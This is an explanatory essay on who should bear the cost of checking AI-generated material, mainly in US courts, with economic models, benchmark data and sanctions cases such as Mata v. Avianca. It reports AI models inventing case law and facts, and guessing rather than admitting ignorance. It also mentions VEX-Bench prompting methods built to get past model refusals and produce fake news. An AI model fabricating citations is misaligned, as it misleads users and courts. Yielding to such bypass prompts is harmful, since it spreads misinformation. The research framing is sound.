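# Who should check AI output? Allocating the burden of verification in courts and other institutions

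## What is a verification burden, and what has cheap AI output changed?

A verification burden is the duty to spend one's own time and money finding out whether material is genuine and correct. Courts, scientific journals, research funders and software projects all depend on somebody carrying it. Generative AI has cut the time and money needed to produce a plausible brief, paper or recording to almost nothing. It has made checking one easier too, but much less so, and unevenly. Institutions therefore have to decide whether the burden falls on the person who submits the material, the opponent, the institution that receives it, or the company that built the AI system.

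In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 suit in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief that relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a supposed 2018 federal appeals court decision that a chatbot had invented. Software can draft such text in minutes, but disproving it takes longer. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, since the citation might contain a typing error or the decision might be in another database. There is also a real *Varghese* case against a different Chinese company, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, so someone has to open it and rule it out. The invented opinion also cited other invented cases, each of which needs its own search. Checking a brief with several such citations can take an opponent and a judge hours.

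The lawyers who filed that brief were its producer, meaning the person or organisation that submits AI-made material, as distinct from the developer, the company behind the AI system. The airline's lawyers and the judge were recipients, people who must act on the material. The producer had a professional duty to check the case before filing, and when the lawyers didn't, the verification burden passed to the recipients.

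### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts have older terms for who must show what. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence to make a question worth deciding. A customer who sues a shop over a fall must offer some evidence that the floor was wet, or the judge will end the case before it reaches a jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the customer loses if the jurors find the evidence about the floor evenly balanced.

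These rules determine who loses when proof is missing, but not who has to investigate. A party that offers a recording may have to show that it is genuine, and one sentence of testimony may be enough. An opponent who suspects a fake then has to hire an analyst, and so bears most of the cost even though the formal burden is on the party offering the recording.

An item of evidence can also be doubtful in two ways. Authentication means showing that the item is what its proponent, the party offering it, says it is. Reliability means that the method or system behind the item gives correct results. A printout from a faulty breath-testing machine can be authentic and still wrong about the driver. AI raises both doubts. A deepfake, which is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI and presented as genuine, is a problem of authentication, while a program that estimates a car's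 speed from genuine footage may be unreliable.

US federal courts apply a low standard to authentication. The proponent needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine, which means that a reasonable juror could find it genuine. A voicemail reaches the jury once a woman testifies that she recognises her brother's voice, even if the judge doubts her. The standard is higher for an expert's method. The judge must personally find it reliable by a preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not". If the judge thinks the method is just as likely to be unreliable as reliable, the jury doesn't hear the expert. The standard therefore affects how much checking the proponent must do before the evidence is admitted, and how much is left for the opponent.

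### Why checking costs more than producing

The cost of producing AI text is easy to estimate. OpenAI charges $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A 5,000-word brief is perhaps 7,000 tokens, so the text costs about 28 cents from Astra and 7 cents from Sol. The reasoning a model generates before it answers adds to the cost, sometimes heavily. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost an average of $7.76 per task on the firm's hard tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). That would pay for about a minute and a half of a lawyer's time at an assumed $300 an hour.

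Easily produced text does more damage when readers can't tell that it is careless. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the way a text looked used to be a rough guide to the care behind it. Writing a plausible scientific paper took expertise, data and months of revision, so a competent-looking manuscript was some evidence that a serious person had worked on it. Reviewers relied on that filter without thinking about it. AI can now produce such a manuscript without that effort, so looking competent is no longer evidence of serious work. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, extends the point to courts, elections, finance and journalism, whose routines developed when certain proofs were hard to fake. People in those institutions treat a familiar voice as identification and paperwork that looks right as probably right. They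 also assume that a human being has time to review whatever is important.

Another reason is that several readers may repeat the same check. Ma observes that an author works out the structure of an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it must rebuild that structure for themselves. In a lawsuit, the opponent's lawyer, the judge's clerk and perhaps an appeal court may all look up the same citation.

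The rebuilding is hardest for what Ma calls validity, which is whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can often guess from an abstract whether a paper is new or important. To judge validity, the reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the links hold. Ordinary prose hides most of those links. Ma adds that an author who leaves the writing to an AI system may never have worked them out. In court, the lawyer who signed such a brief may therefore be unable to help explain it.

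Ma also states that, across the whole system, the effort of verifying one item multiplied by the number of items must stay within what the community of checkers can supply. If submissions double and each check takes the same effort, either the supply of checking doubles or some material goes unchecked, a pressure peer reviewers already feel.

Ma doubts that better AI would close the gap by itself, for two reasons. The first, which seems right, is that careless or dishonest producers can keep using weak systems however good the best ones become. The second is that a better generator lets one person produce many more items, whereas somebody must apply a better checker to every item. This is less convincing, because checking software can also run on thousands of items at once, and its price falls along with the price of models. Ma's evidence that automated checkers miss most serious errors comes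 from benchmarks older than the models of late 2026, so the size of the gap still has to be measured.

### What VEX-Bench measured

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) put a price on both sides for false and misleading news articles. The researchers tested seven language models on 60 topics from six fields, including health, finance and politics. In one task, the model invented a false article from only a topic. In the other, it rewrote a real article to make it misleading. The researchers ran each combination of model, topic and task with seven prompting methods, several of them designed to get past a model's refusals. This gave 5,880 attempts, including those where the model refused or returned unusable text.

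Another model, GPT-5.2, then rated every usable article from 1 to 5 on five points:

- how many specific, checkable claims it contained
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how credible its sources looked
- how well it passed for real journalism
- how much effort it would take to verify

Two human annotators rated a sample of 100 articles on the same scales. The model's agreement with them ranged from tentative to reliable by the usual thresholds for such work. The overall VEX score is the share of attempts that produced a usable article, times the share that the model did not refuse, times the average of the five ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high-scoring method therefore yields plenty of material that looks both worth checking and laborious to check.

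For the cost comparison an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, fact-checked the articles. The averages per article were these:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
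| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The cost of checking ranges only from about 15 to 22 cents, while the price of writing varies more than thirtyfold. So the two ratios above 100 mostly reflect how cheap the cheapest writers have become, and only slightly how hard their articles were to check.

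The price estimates are rough. Huang and colleagues took the writing costs from the model providers' usage data but estimated the checking costs, charging 2.5 cents per web search and inferring token use from the length of the agent's transcripts. Search makes up about two-thirds of the checking cost. If searches were free, the overall ratio of checking cost to writing cost would drop from about 12 to a little over 4. The averages also leave out refused and failed attempts, which makes writing look somewhat cheaper than it was.

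A bigger limitation for courts is that a machine did the checking. At $300 an hour, 18 cents buys about two seconds of a lawyer's time, so the gap is far wider than 12 to 1 where a person has to do the work. Where a court could trust a machine's check, though, checking would cost almost nothing. The 18 cents is also only the cost of attempting a check, and claims that needed an expert or non-public records stayed unresolved. Finally, the test used deliberate falsehoods written as news, while most bad court filings come from people who believed what the software gave them or did not look.

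Two of the findings still carry over fairly well. How credible an article's sources looked was almost unrelated to whether its claims held up, which directly supports Ma's view that surface quality no longer works as a filter. When models invented articles, they tended to combine real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with people who do not exist. The *Varghese* citation similarly combined a real court with a made-up decision.

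### How often models still invent

Leading models differ widely in how often they make up facts. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields that include law, health and software engineering. In November 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October it had reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

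It would be easy to misread these numbers as the share of a model's statements that are false. By the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42 in every hundred and comes to about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 17. The questions are hard by design, and the firm recently removed the ones that models had mastered, so these figures are not comparable with older ones, and error rates in everyday use are likely to differ.

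For legal work, though, how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer matters most. A lawyer with a weak argument asks for a precedent that may not exist, and a model that tends to guess rather than decline to answer is more likely to invent one. The producer's choice of model therefore affects how much recipients must check, and they usually cannot tell which model the producer used.

Specialised legal research tools retrieve real documents first and write from those, which reduces invention but doesn't end it. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library reports. That result is out of date because the underlying models have changed several times, and the newer legal benchmarks measure other things. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* had Claude Fable 5 in first place on October 1, 2026, with 88.56% accuracy,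 but on legal reasoning tasks, which show little about invented citations. A test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey is more relevant. It covers 120 private tasks and gives no credit to work that contains a material invention, however good the rest is, but it includes invention in an overall score and gives no separate rate for it.

### Where checking is cheap

How much work a check takes depends heavily on the kind of claim. The legal database Lexis has been preparing labels for four kinds of false authority, listed by UNC Law Library, which range from easy to hard to check. A citation that matches nothing takes seconds to look up, and automated citation checkers can do it for a whole brief. A made-up case name attached to a real but unrelated citation takes a little longer, because the link works and somebody has to notice that it leads to a different case. To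 catch an invented quotation from a real case, somebody must open the case and search the text. The hardest to check is an invented holding, where the case exists but the brief misstates what the court decided. A lookup won't catch that, so somebody has to read and understand the opinion, and lawyers can disagree in good faith about the result.

Even the easy lookup depends on the database being free of fake cases. When the *Mata* judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions order as a warning, both Lexis and its competitor Westlaw at first included the full text, with working links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days, both replaced the text with an image.

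Mathematics has gone furthest in making checking easy, since a computer can verify a proof that its author has written in a formal language. Much of what reaches a court is much harder to check. There is no register for looking up whether a voicemail is real, and an opponent who wants to test an AI system's analysis of a video may need both an expert and access to the system. Such material fits the top level of VEX-Bench's scale for verification effort, which covers material with several claims that each need an expert, some of which may never be verifiable.

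## In principle, who should pay for checking?

Lawyers and economists worked out most of the relevant theory long before chatbots, while studying accidents, crimes and junk email. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the "cheapest cost avoider" should pay for an accident, meaning the person who could have prevented the harm for the least money. If a $5 guard on a machine prevents injuries that workers could otherwise avoid only by working at half speed, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard. With a court brief, that person seems to be the lawyer who files it, since she can delete a doubtful citation before anyone else spends time on it.

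Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a test that courts could use. The court decides which party was better placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment, and leaves the loss with that party. The court doesn't have to weigh the precaution itself. Being able to act matters as much as knowing. An opposing party, for example, may be good at spotting fake cases but can't stop the other side from filing them.

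According to a summary of his argument in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo objected that courts can't reliably identify the cheaper cost avoider, because technology keeps changing and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. This is a serious problem for AI, because a new tool can change within months who checks most cheaply. Institutions therefore have reason to revisit the answer often, but they still have to assign the cost to someone in the meantime.

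### A model of one brief

Suppose a lawyer has used AI to draft a brief with twenty citations and is deciding whether to check them. All the numbers here are invented, and everyone's time costs $300 an hour.

- **C**, the cost of checking, is $600, at six minutes per citation.
- **e**, the chance that the unchecked brief contains at least one fabricated citation, is 20%. An error rate of about 1.1% per citation would give that result.
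- **L**, the filer's own loss from a fabrication, such as rewriting and a weaker argument, is $500.
- **H**, the harm to everyone else, is $6,000, for ten hours of the opponent's time and ten of the court's. If nobody notices the fabrication, the harm is a worse decision instead of lost hours, and the example keeps it at $6,000.
- **d** is the chance that somebody detects a fabrication, and **F** is the penalty that follows.

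If a check catches every fabrication and the filer cares only about money, she checks when

C < e × (d × F + L).

Society as a whole gains from the check when

C < e × (L + H).

The penalty is missing from the second line because a fine costs the filer exactly what it brings in for somebody else.

Checking this brief costs $600 and prevents an average loss of 20% × $6,500 = $1,300, so it is worthwhile for society. Without a penalty, though, checking saves the filer only 20% × $500 = $100, so she doesn't check. She will check only if d × F exceeds $2,500. That requires a penalty of about $2,780 if recipients detect 90% of fabrications, and $25,000 if they detect 10%.

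Those penalties are only just enough to make a filer check if checking costs her $600, and a court doesn't know what each filer's check costs. The court can avoid this problem by setting the penalty at H ÷ d, which is about $6,670 at 90% detection and $60,000 at 10%. The filer then faces the whole expected harm, so she checks exactly when society would want her to.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same gap across a whole economy. In their model, companies that deploy AI agents choose how much to spend on verification, but each bears only a fraction of the harm its agents cause. The smaller that fraction, the less they check, and at zero they stop checking. In the example above, a filer who faces no penalty bears $500 of a $6,500 loss, or about 8%. Catalini and colleagues add that one company's checking also helps others, because it produces tools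 and shared knowledge about what goes wrong. Their remedies include strict liability and compulsory insurance, both of which increase the share of the harm that companies bear. The paper offers a theory without measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the shortfall in checking is in courts or anywhere else.

### Detection or severity

The idea that a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment reduces offences. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing apart from collecting it. So if people responded only to the average penalty, the cheapest policy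 would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously.

Detecting fabrications in briefs also costs money, because someone on the receiving end has to look for them. If the court examines briefs itself, at the same $600 each, detecting 90% of fabrications means examining 90% of briefs, which costs an average of $540 per brief filed. Adding the filer's own $600 brings the total to $1,140, only $160 less than the $1,300 loss from no checking. If the court instead examines one brief in ten and sets the penalty at $25,000, the total falls to $660. A penalty therefore shifts most of the burden to the producer only if recipients can rely on spot checks.

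Higher fines can make up for low detection only to a point. A filer with $5,000 in savings can't pay $25,000, so at 10% detection her expected loss per fabrication is at most $500, far below the $2,500 needed. Becker also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, and a judge may hesitate to ruin a lawyer over one bad citation.

The filer may also misjudge the risk. A lawyer who thinks her brief has a 1% chance of containing a fabrication, when the true chance is 20%, will check only if the penalty exceeds about $66,000 when 90% of fabrications are detected, or $595,000 when 10% are. Telling her the true error rate would be much easier than raising the penalty that high. Since most bad filings come from people who trusted the software or didn't look, misjudged risk may be the biggest weakness of deterrence here.

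### When a duty stops a worthwhile filing

A duty to check also falls on people who would have done little harm without it. Suppose a careful lawyer uses a reliable research tool, and her unchecked brief has only a 2% chance of containing a fabrication. The filing is worth $500 to her after her other costs. Without a check, it causes an average loss of 2% × $6,500 = $130, so society gains $370. If a court orders every filer to do the full $600 check, she drops the filing and the $370 is lost. If the court instead penalized fabrications after the event, she could skip the check and still file, because her risk is low.

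Penalties can also discourage good filings when courts make mistakes. Suppose a court wrongly penalises 2% of the careful filers whose briefs it examines, perhaps because it can't find an obscure but real case. At 90% detection and a $2,780 penalty, a careful filer loses $50 on average. At 10% detection and a $25,000 penalty, her average loss is the same, but she faces a 1-in-500 chance of owing $25,000. That risk may well keep someone with little money from filing.

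Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this trade-off to determine how strong the evidence must be before a court imposes liability. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind a change in the threshold would affect, and on what society gains or loses as a result. Kaplow finds that the best threshold has almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more than 50% likely. Courts should demand very strong evidence where harmful acts do little damage and a rule might discourage a lot of useful activity. Weaker evidence should be enough where the damage is extreme and there is little useful activity to discourage.

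This suggests that courts should not treat all errors in AI filings alike. A court can penalise a fabricated citation with little risk of frightening careful lawyers, because looking it up usually shows whether the case exists. Readily penalising misstatements of what a real case decided would discourage legitimate arguments, so courts should require stronger evidence of carelessness before penalising them.

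### Five instruments compared

Penalties are only one way to make producers check. The table compares them with four others in the model, and divides charges into a nonrefundable fee and a deposit that careful filers get back.

| Instrument | What a filer risks by skipping the check | What a careful filer pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty afterwards ($2,780) | $500 on average at 90% detection, $56 at 10% | Only mistaken penalties | Recipients who look and filers who can pay |
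| Certification beforehand | Nothing directly, but a false signature can bring a heavier penalty | A few minutes | The same as a penalty |
| Flat fee ($200) | Nothing extra | $200 | Bad filings being worth less to their filers than good ones |
| Refundable deposit ($2,780) | The same as with the penalty | The use of the money for a while | Recipients who look and filers with cash |
| Cap on volume | Nothing extra | Any good filings above the cap | Filers not using several names |
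| Presumption against unproved material | The argument that the citation supported | The cost of attaching proof | Proof that is hard to fake |

Certification doesn't reduce the work of checking, and a filer who skipped the check can still sign. But it may change what she believes. A form warning that AI systems invent cases could correct the 1% estimate in the earlier example, and once she has signed it, she can't use ignorance as an excuse. Certification adds almost no work for a careful filer, so it can be worth having even if it changes only a few people's behaviour.

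A cap limits the number of items submitted, and so the total work of checking, but it doesn't give anyone a direct reason to check a particular item. Someone who may submit only three papers a year will probably also choose the best three. Unlike a penalty, a cap protects recipients even when they detect nothing, but it restricts a careful person with ten good papers as much as a careless one.

#### Fees, deposits and bonds

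The best-known proposal for placing the burden on senders is Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). For each email, the sender's computer would solve a small puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and attach the answer. The recipient's software would discard the email if the answer was wrong.

The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. One proposed example is finding a square root modulo a large prime, where only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts. Finding the root of a 1,024-bit number takes roughly a thousand multiplications or more, while checking it takes one. The designers can adjust the difficulty so that solving takes, say, ten seconds and checking takes a hundredth of a second. Solving many puzzles together must also take as much work as solving them separately, so that a sender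 with a million recipients has to do the work a million times. At ten seconds each, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day, while someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay. Adam Back later rediscovered the idea and used it in a system called HashCash, as Abadi recounts in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions*.

Dwork and Naor also tried to protect legitimate senders. Recipients could keep a list of people who could write to them without solving a puzzle, and an authority could hold a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles, to be used for approved bulk mail such as a conference announcement. The authority would charge a fee for this and could pass the money on to the recipients.

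The scheme's quick check confirms only that the sender's computer did some work, not that the message is true. In the brief model, a filer pays the same fee whether or not she has read her cases, so the fee gives her no reason to read them. A fee helps when each bad item is worth very little to its sender, as with spam, and is profitable only because sending is free. But a brief with a fabricated citation may be worth thousands of dollars to the filer, and a fee high enough to stop it would stop many honest filings first.

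Dwork and Naor acknowledged that the computation serves no purpose beyond deterrence, and hoped for a scheme in which the work would also be useful. One candidate is Ma's proposal that scientists attach a "blueprint" to each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author's effort would save every later reader some work. An author could still have AI produce a careless blueprint, but a reader could test a single link without reconstructing the whole argument.

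A deposit can target errors more closely than a fee. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for factual claims published online. The creator stakes a "veracity bond" on the content. Anyone who thinks a claim is false can stake an equal amount and present evidence, and a randomly selected jury decides. The loser's stake goes to the winner and the jurors. If no challenge succeeds, the creator gets the bond back. Jurors also post a smaller bond, which they lose if they don't turn up or if reviewers rate their work badly.

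Bonds also pay people to look for errors, which penalties paid to the state don't do, but the bond has to be large enough to make searching worthwhile. Suppose a search costs $600, jurors take a fifth of a lost bond, and the challenger gets the rest. If 20% of items contain an error that a challenger can prove, the expected reward is 16% of the bond, so the bond must be at least $3,750 to cover the search. If creators become careful and only 2% of items contain such errors, it must be at least $37,500. A bond of fixed size therefore rewards searching less as errors become rarer. Barbosa and colleagues call their paper exploratory. In court, many litigants couldn't afford a bond of thousands of dollars.

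#### Presumptions and the burden of production

Under a presumption against unproved material, the recipient ignores a claim until the producer proves it, so nobody has to catch careless producers. The disadvantage is that careful producers must also prove things nobody would have doubted.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, give a rule for deciding when that is worthwhile. They study the burden of production, and assume that both parties know what the evidence would show. The party with the burden then presents evidence only if it helps that party, and the other party presents nothing. So the court keeps costs down by giving the burden to the filer when

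chance the claim is true × filer's cost of proving it < chance it is false × opponent's cost of disproving it.

Suppose one citation in the brief has a 1.1% chance of being fabricated. The filer can produce a copy of a real case for $30, while proving that a case doesn't exist costs the opponent $300. Putting the burden on the filer then costs about $30 on average (98.9% × $30), compared with about $3 for putting it on the opponent (1.1% × $300). Presuming that the citation is real is therefore cheaper, even though proof costs the opponent ten times as much. For similar reasons, courts presume that a posted letter arrived, which is one of Hay and Spier's examples.

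The answer changes once a quick search fails to find the case. If searches fail for 95% of fabricated cases and 2% of real ones, the chance that the case is fabricated rises to about 35%. Giving the filer the burden then costs about $20 on average, compared with $104 for giving it to the opponent. Hay and Spier find the same pattern in existing law. Patients normally have to prove that a surgeon was careless, but if the surgeon left an instrument inside the patient, the surgeon has to produce evidence of care. A sensible rule would therefore presume that citations are real, but require the filer to produce the case as soon as a search fails to find it. She should have to produce it from a recognised database, since a chatbot can also invent the text of an opinion.

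The argument's weak point is its assumption that both parties know the truth. An opponent who doesn't know which of twenty citations is fake has to look up all twenty, and has to do the same for briefs with no fake citations. Hay and Spier make the same point about courts that investigate for themselves, which pay for the investigation whatever it finds. Having to check everything hardly matters when a search costs a few cents, but when an expert has to examine a recording, it strengthens the case for making the producer offer more proof at the start.

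A different objection is that the burden of proof affects incentives as well as costs. Sanchirico (2008) argues in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. For example, if a filer must either spend $300 proving that she checked her brief or pay a $2,780 penalty, being careful leaves her only $2,480 better off than being careless. If the opponent must instead prove carelessness and can do so, a careful filer pays nothing and is the full $2,780 better off. The argument fits disputes about whether the lawyer took care, provided the opponent can get the evidence. It matters less for whether a cited case exists, which the filer can show for a few dollars.

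### When the producer is not the cheapest checker

There are good general reasons for the claim that the producer should always do the checking. The producer usually has the sources at hand, can fix an error before it spreads, and can check once so that the opponent and the court don't each have to. A lawyer who read the cases while writing has already done most of the checking. But in at least three situations, someone else can do it with less work.

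**The producer may lack expertise.** Suppose a tenant without a lawyer wants to file a claim worth $800 to her. She has no legal database and would need 40 hours to check her citations. At $25 an hour, checking would cost her $1,000, so she won't file if she has to do it herself. A court clerk could check them for $600, which would leave society $200 better off than if she hadn't filed. The tenant is also a poor choice under Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, because she may not recognise an invented case. Free checking by the court reduces her reason to be careful and would encourage some people to file far more, but a cap on free checks could limit that without shutting her out.

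**The developer may hold the information.** A lawyer who offers an AI program's estimate of a car's speed can't tell from the output how often the program is wrong. Suppose a proper test costs the developer $200,000 and parties use the program in 10,000 cases. That is $20 per case, compared with perhaps $5,000 for each party who hires an expert to test it separately. The developer can also repair the program, while the lawyer can only decide not to use it. But the lawyer knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether the footage was too dark for the program to work properly, so each can check a different part at the lowest cost.

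**A shared tool may check everyone's work cheaply.** Suppose 100 lawyers each file a brief like the one above. Checking them all by hand costs $60,000. If the court instead runs every brief through an automated citation checker for $2 each, and a clerk spends half an hour on each of the 30 briefs it flags, checking costs $4,700. If the tool misses two of the 20 briefs containing fabrications, the remaining harm is $13,000, for a total of $17,700, assuming the other filers can correct their errors cheaply. The shared tool is much better value despite its mistakes. Filers could and should run the same tool themselves, but recipients would have to trust that they had, whereas a check run by the court gives everybody the same result.

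This is also the main qualification to Catalini and colleagues' view that verification is the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of verifying a task equals the checker's wage, times how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, divided by the checker's experience. That reasonably describes judging whether a business strategy will succeed, which may take years, but not a database lookup, where a machine gives the answer in seconds. They recognise that some results are easy to verify, and that records of how a result came about can make others easier. In their model, checking can also become more expensive, because people learn to verify by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, there will be fewer experienced checkers later. Looking up citations, often the job of a law firm's most junior lawyers, is routine work of this kind.

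Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the text. The risk depends on what the tool does. Software that searches a database of real cases doesn't rely on a language model's memory, so it can catch a case that the model invented. But if a brief misstates what a real case decided, a second language model may misread the opinion in the same way as the first. A court that relied on the second model would record the brief as checked, and the opponent might see no reason to read the case.

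## How do courts punish filings that cite cases an AI invented?

Courts punish invented citations mostly with rules written long before chatbots. US federal judges can choose from several, which differ mainly in what the judge must find about the lawyer's state of mind. Some require only carelessness, while others require bad faith, meaning the lawyer knew the filing was false or behaved so badly that the judge may treat it as the same thing. This matters because most lawyers who file invented cases don't know the cases are invented.

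| Legal basis | What it covers | State of mind | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | Papers filed in federal trial courts, except in disputes over discovery | Carelessness if the opponent asks for sanctions, something worse if the judge acts unprompted | Whatever is enough to deter repetition |
| Inherent power of the court | Any abuse of the court's process | Bad faith or its equivalent | Fines, the opponent's fees, removal from the case, dismissal |
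| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers who needlessly prolong a case | Recklessness in some regions, bad faith in others | The opponent's extra costs and fees |
| Rule 38, Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure | Frivolous appeals | None | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |
| Rule 46(c), Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure | Conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar" | No fixed requirement | Discipline, including fines |
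| Professional conduct rules | Duties to courts and clients | Knowledge for false statements, none for incompetence | Reprimand, suspension or loss of licence |

### What a signature promises

A lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have checked, so honest trust in a chatbot is no defence. A lawyer can lose on a weak theory without breaking the rule. The rule puts the burden of verification on whoever produces the filing, with a penalty for skipping it.

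The procedure is more lenient toward careless filers. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws the brief in that time, the opponent can't file the motion, despite having already done the work of searching for the cases. A judge can also start the process with a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court shouldn't punish them. The 21-day period doesn't apply then, but any fine goes to the court, not to the opponent who found the fake cases.

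Appeals courts require more serious misconduct for sanctions when the judge, rather than the opposing party, starts the process, because the lawyer has no chance to withdraw the filing. The standard varies by circuit, the region each appeals court covers. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, requires the judge to find actual bad faith, while the Eleventh, which includes Alabama, requires conduct "akin to contempt". In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama read the Eleventh Circuit's standard as requiring less than actual bad faith.

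Courts can use their inherent power to punish conduct that the written rules don't cover, but the standard is higher. In the Eleventh Circuit, ordinary recklessness isn't enough. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, asks whether the lawyer's position had no merit, whether the lawyer knew or should have known that, and whether the motive was improper.

Section 1927 applies only to a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings". In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out an award of about $13,000 under the statute. The lawyer had sued on false allegations, but they had come to light too early to prolong the case. By the same logic, the statute may not cover a fake citation in a first filing, though it would cover weeks spent defending that citation.

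States set lawyers' professional duties, and most follow the American Bar Association's model rules. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies those rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, competent lawyers must check an AI tool's output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set policies and train their staff, and a lawyer who has given a court false law must correct it. The opinion is only guidance, and state licensing authorities decide whether to discipline a lawyer. The model rule on honesty towards courts forbids only *knowing* falsehoods, and Manasco doubted that Alabama's version covers a lawyer who never checked the citations. The duty of competence doesn't require a knowing falsehood, so it fits the typical case better.

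### From *Mata* to *Johnson v. Dunn*

The *Mata* brief argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit on an injured passenger's claim. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions supporting the argument and got them. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after reading it only for style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find seven of the decisions.

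Neither man withdrew the brief. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the cases, LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed extracts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. The lawyers admitted the truth ten weeks after Avianca's warning. Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted it early. He found that both had acted in bad faith because they made false statements and showed "conscious avoidance" of the truth, and he fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. The publicity was one reason he did not impose harsher sanctions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers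 Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*.

Two years later, lawyers who confessed almost immediately received a heavier penalty. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him hand over documents. The motions contained five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had got them from ChatGPT and added them without checking any. Johnson's lawyers exposed them, and within four days Reeves and his colleagues had admitted everything and apologised.

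Both motions concerned discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain evidence from each other, so Rule 11 didn't apply. Manasco thought this gap was an accident, but she couldn't ignore it and had to use the court's inherent power. To do that, she had to find that Reeves's conduct was equivalent to bad faith, even though he hadn't known the citations were false. She relied on the warnings he had received. Since June 2023 his firm had required written permission and full checks for legal research done with AI, and courts across the country had warned of invented cases. She reasoned that for a lawyer who knew all that, repeatedly checking nothing was "recklessness in the extreme".

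Under this reasoning, courts can more easily treat a failure to check citations as bad faith, rather than carelessness, as warnings about invented cases spread. Schwartz could claim in 2023 that he had never imagined a chatbot inventing a case, but fewer lawyers can make that claim now.

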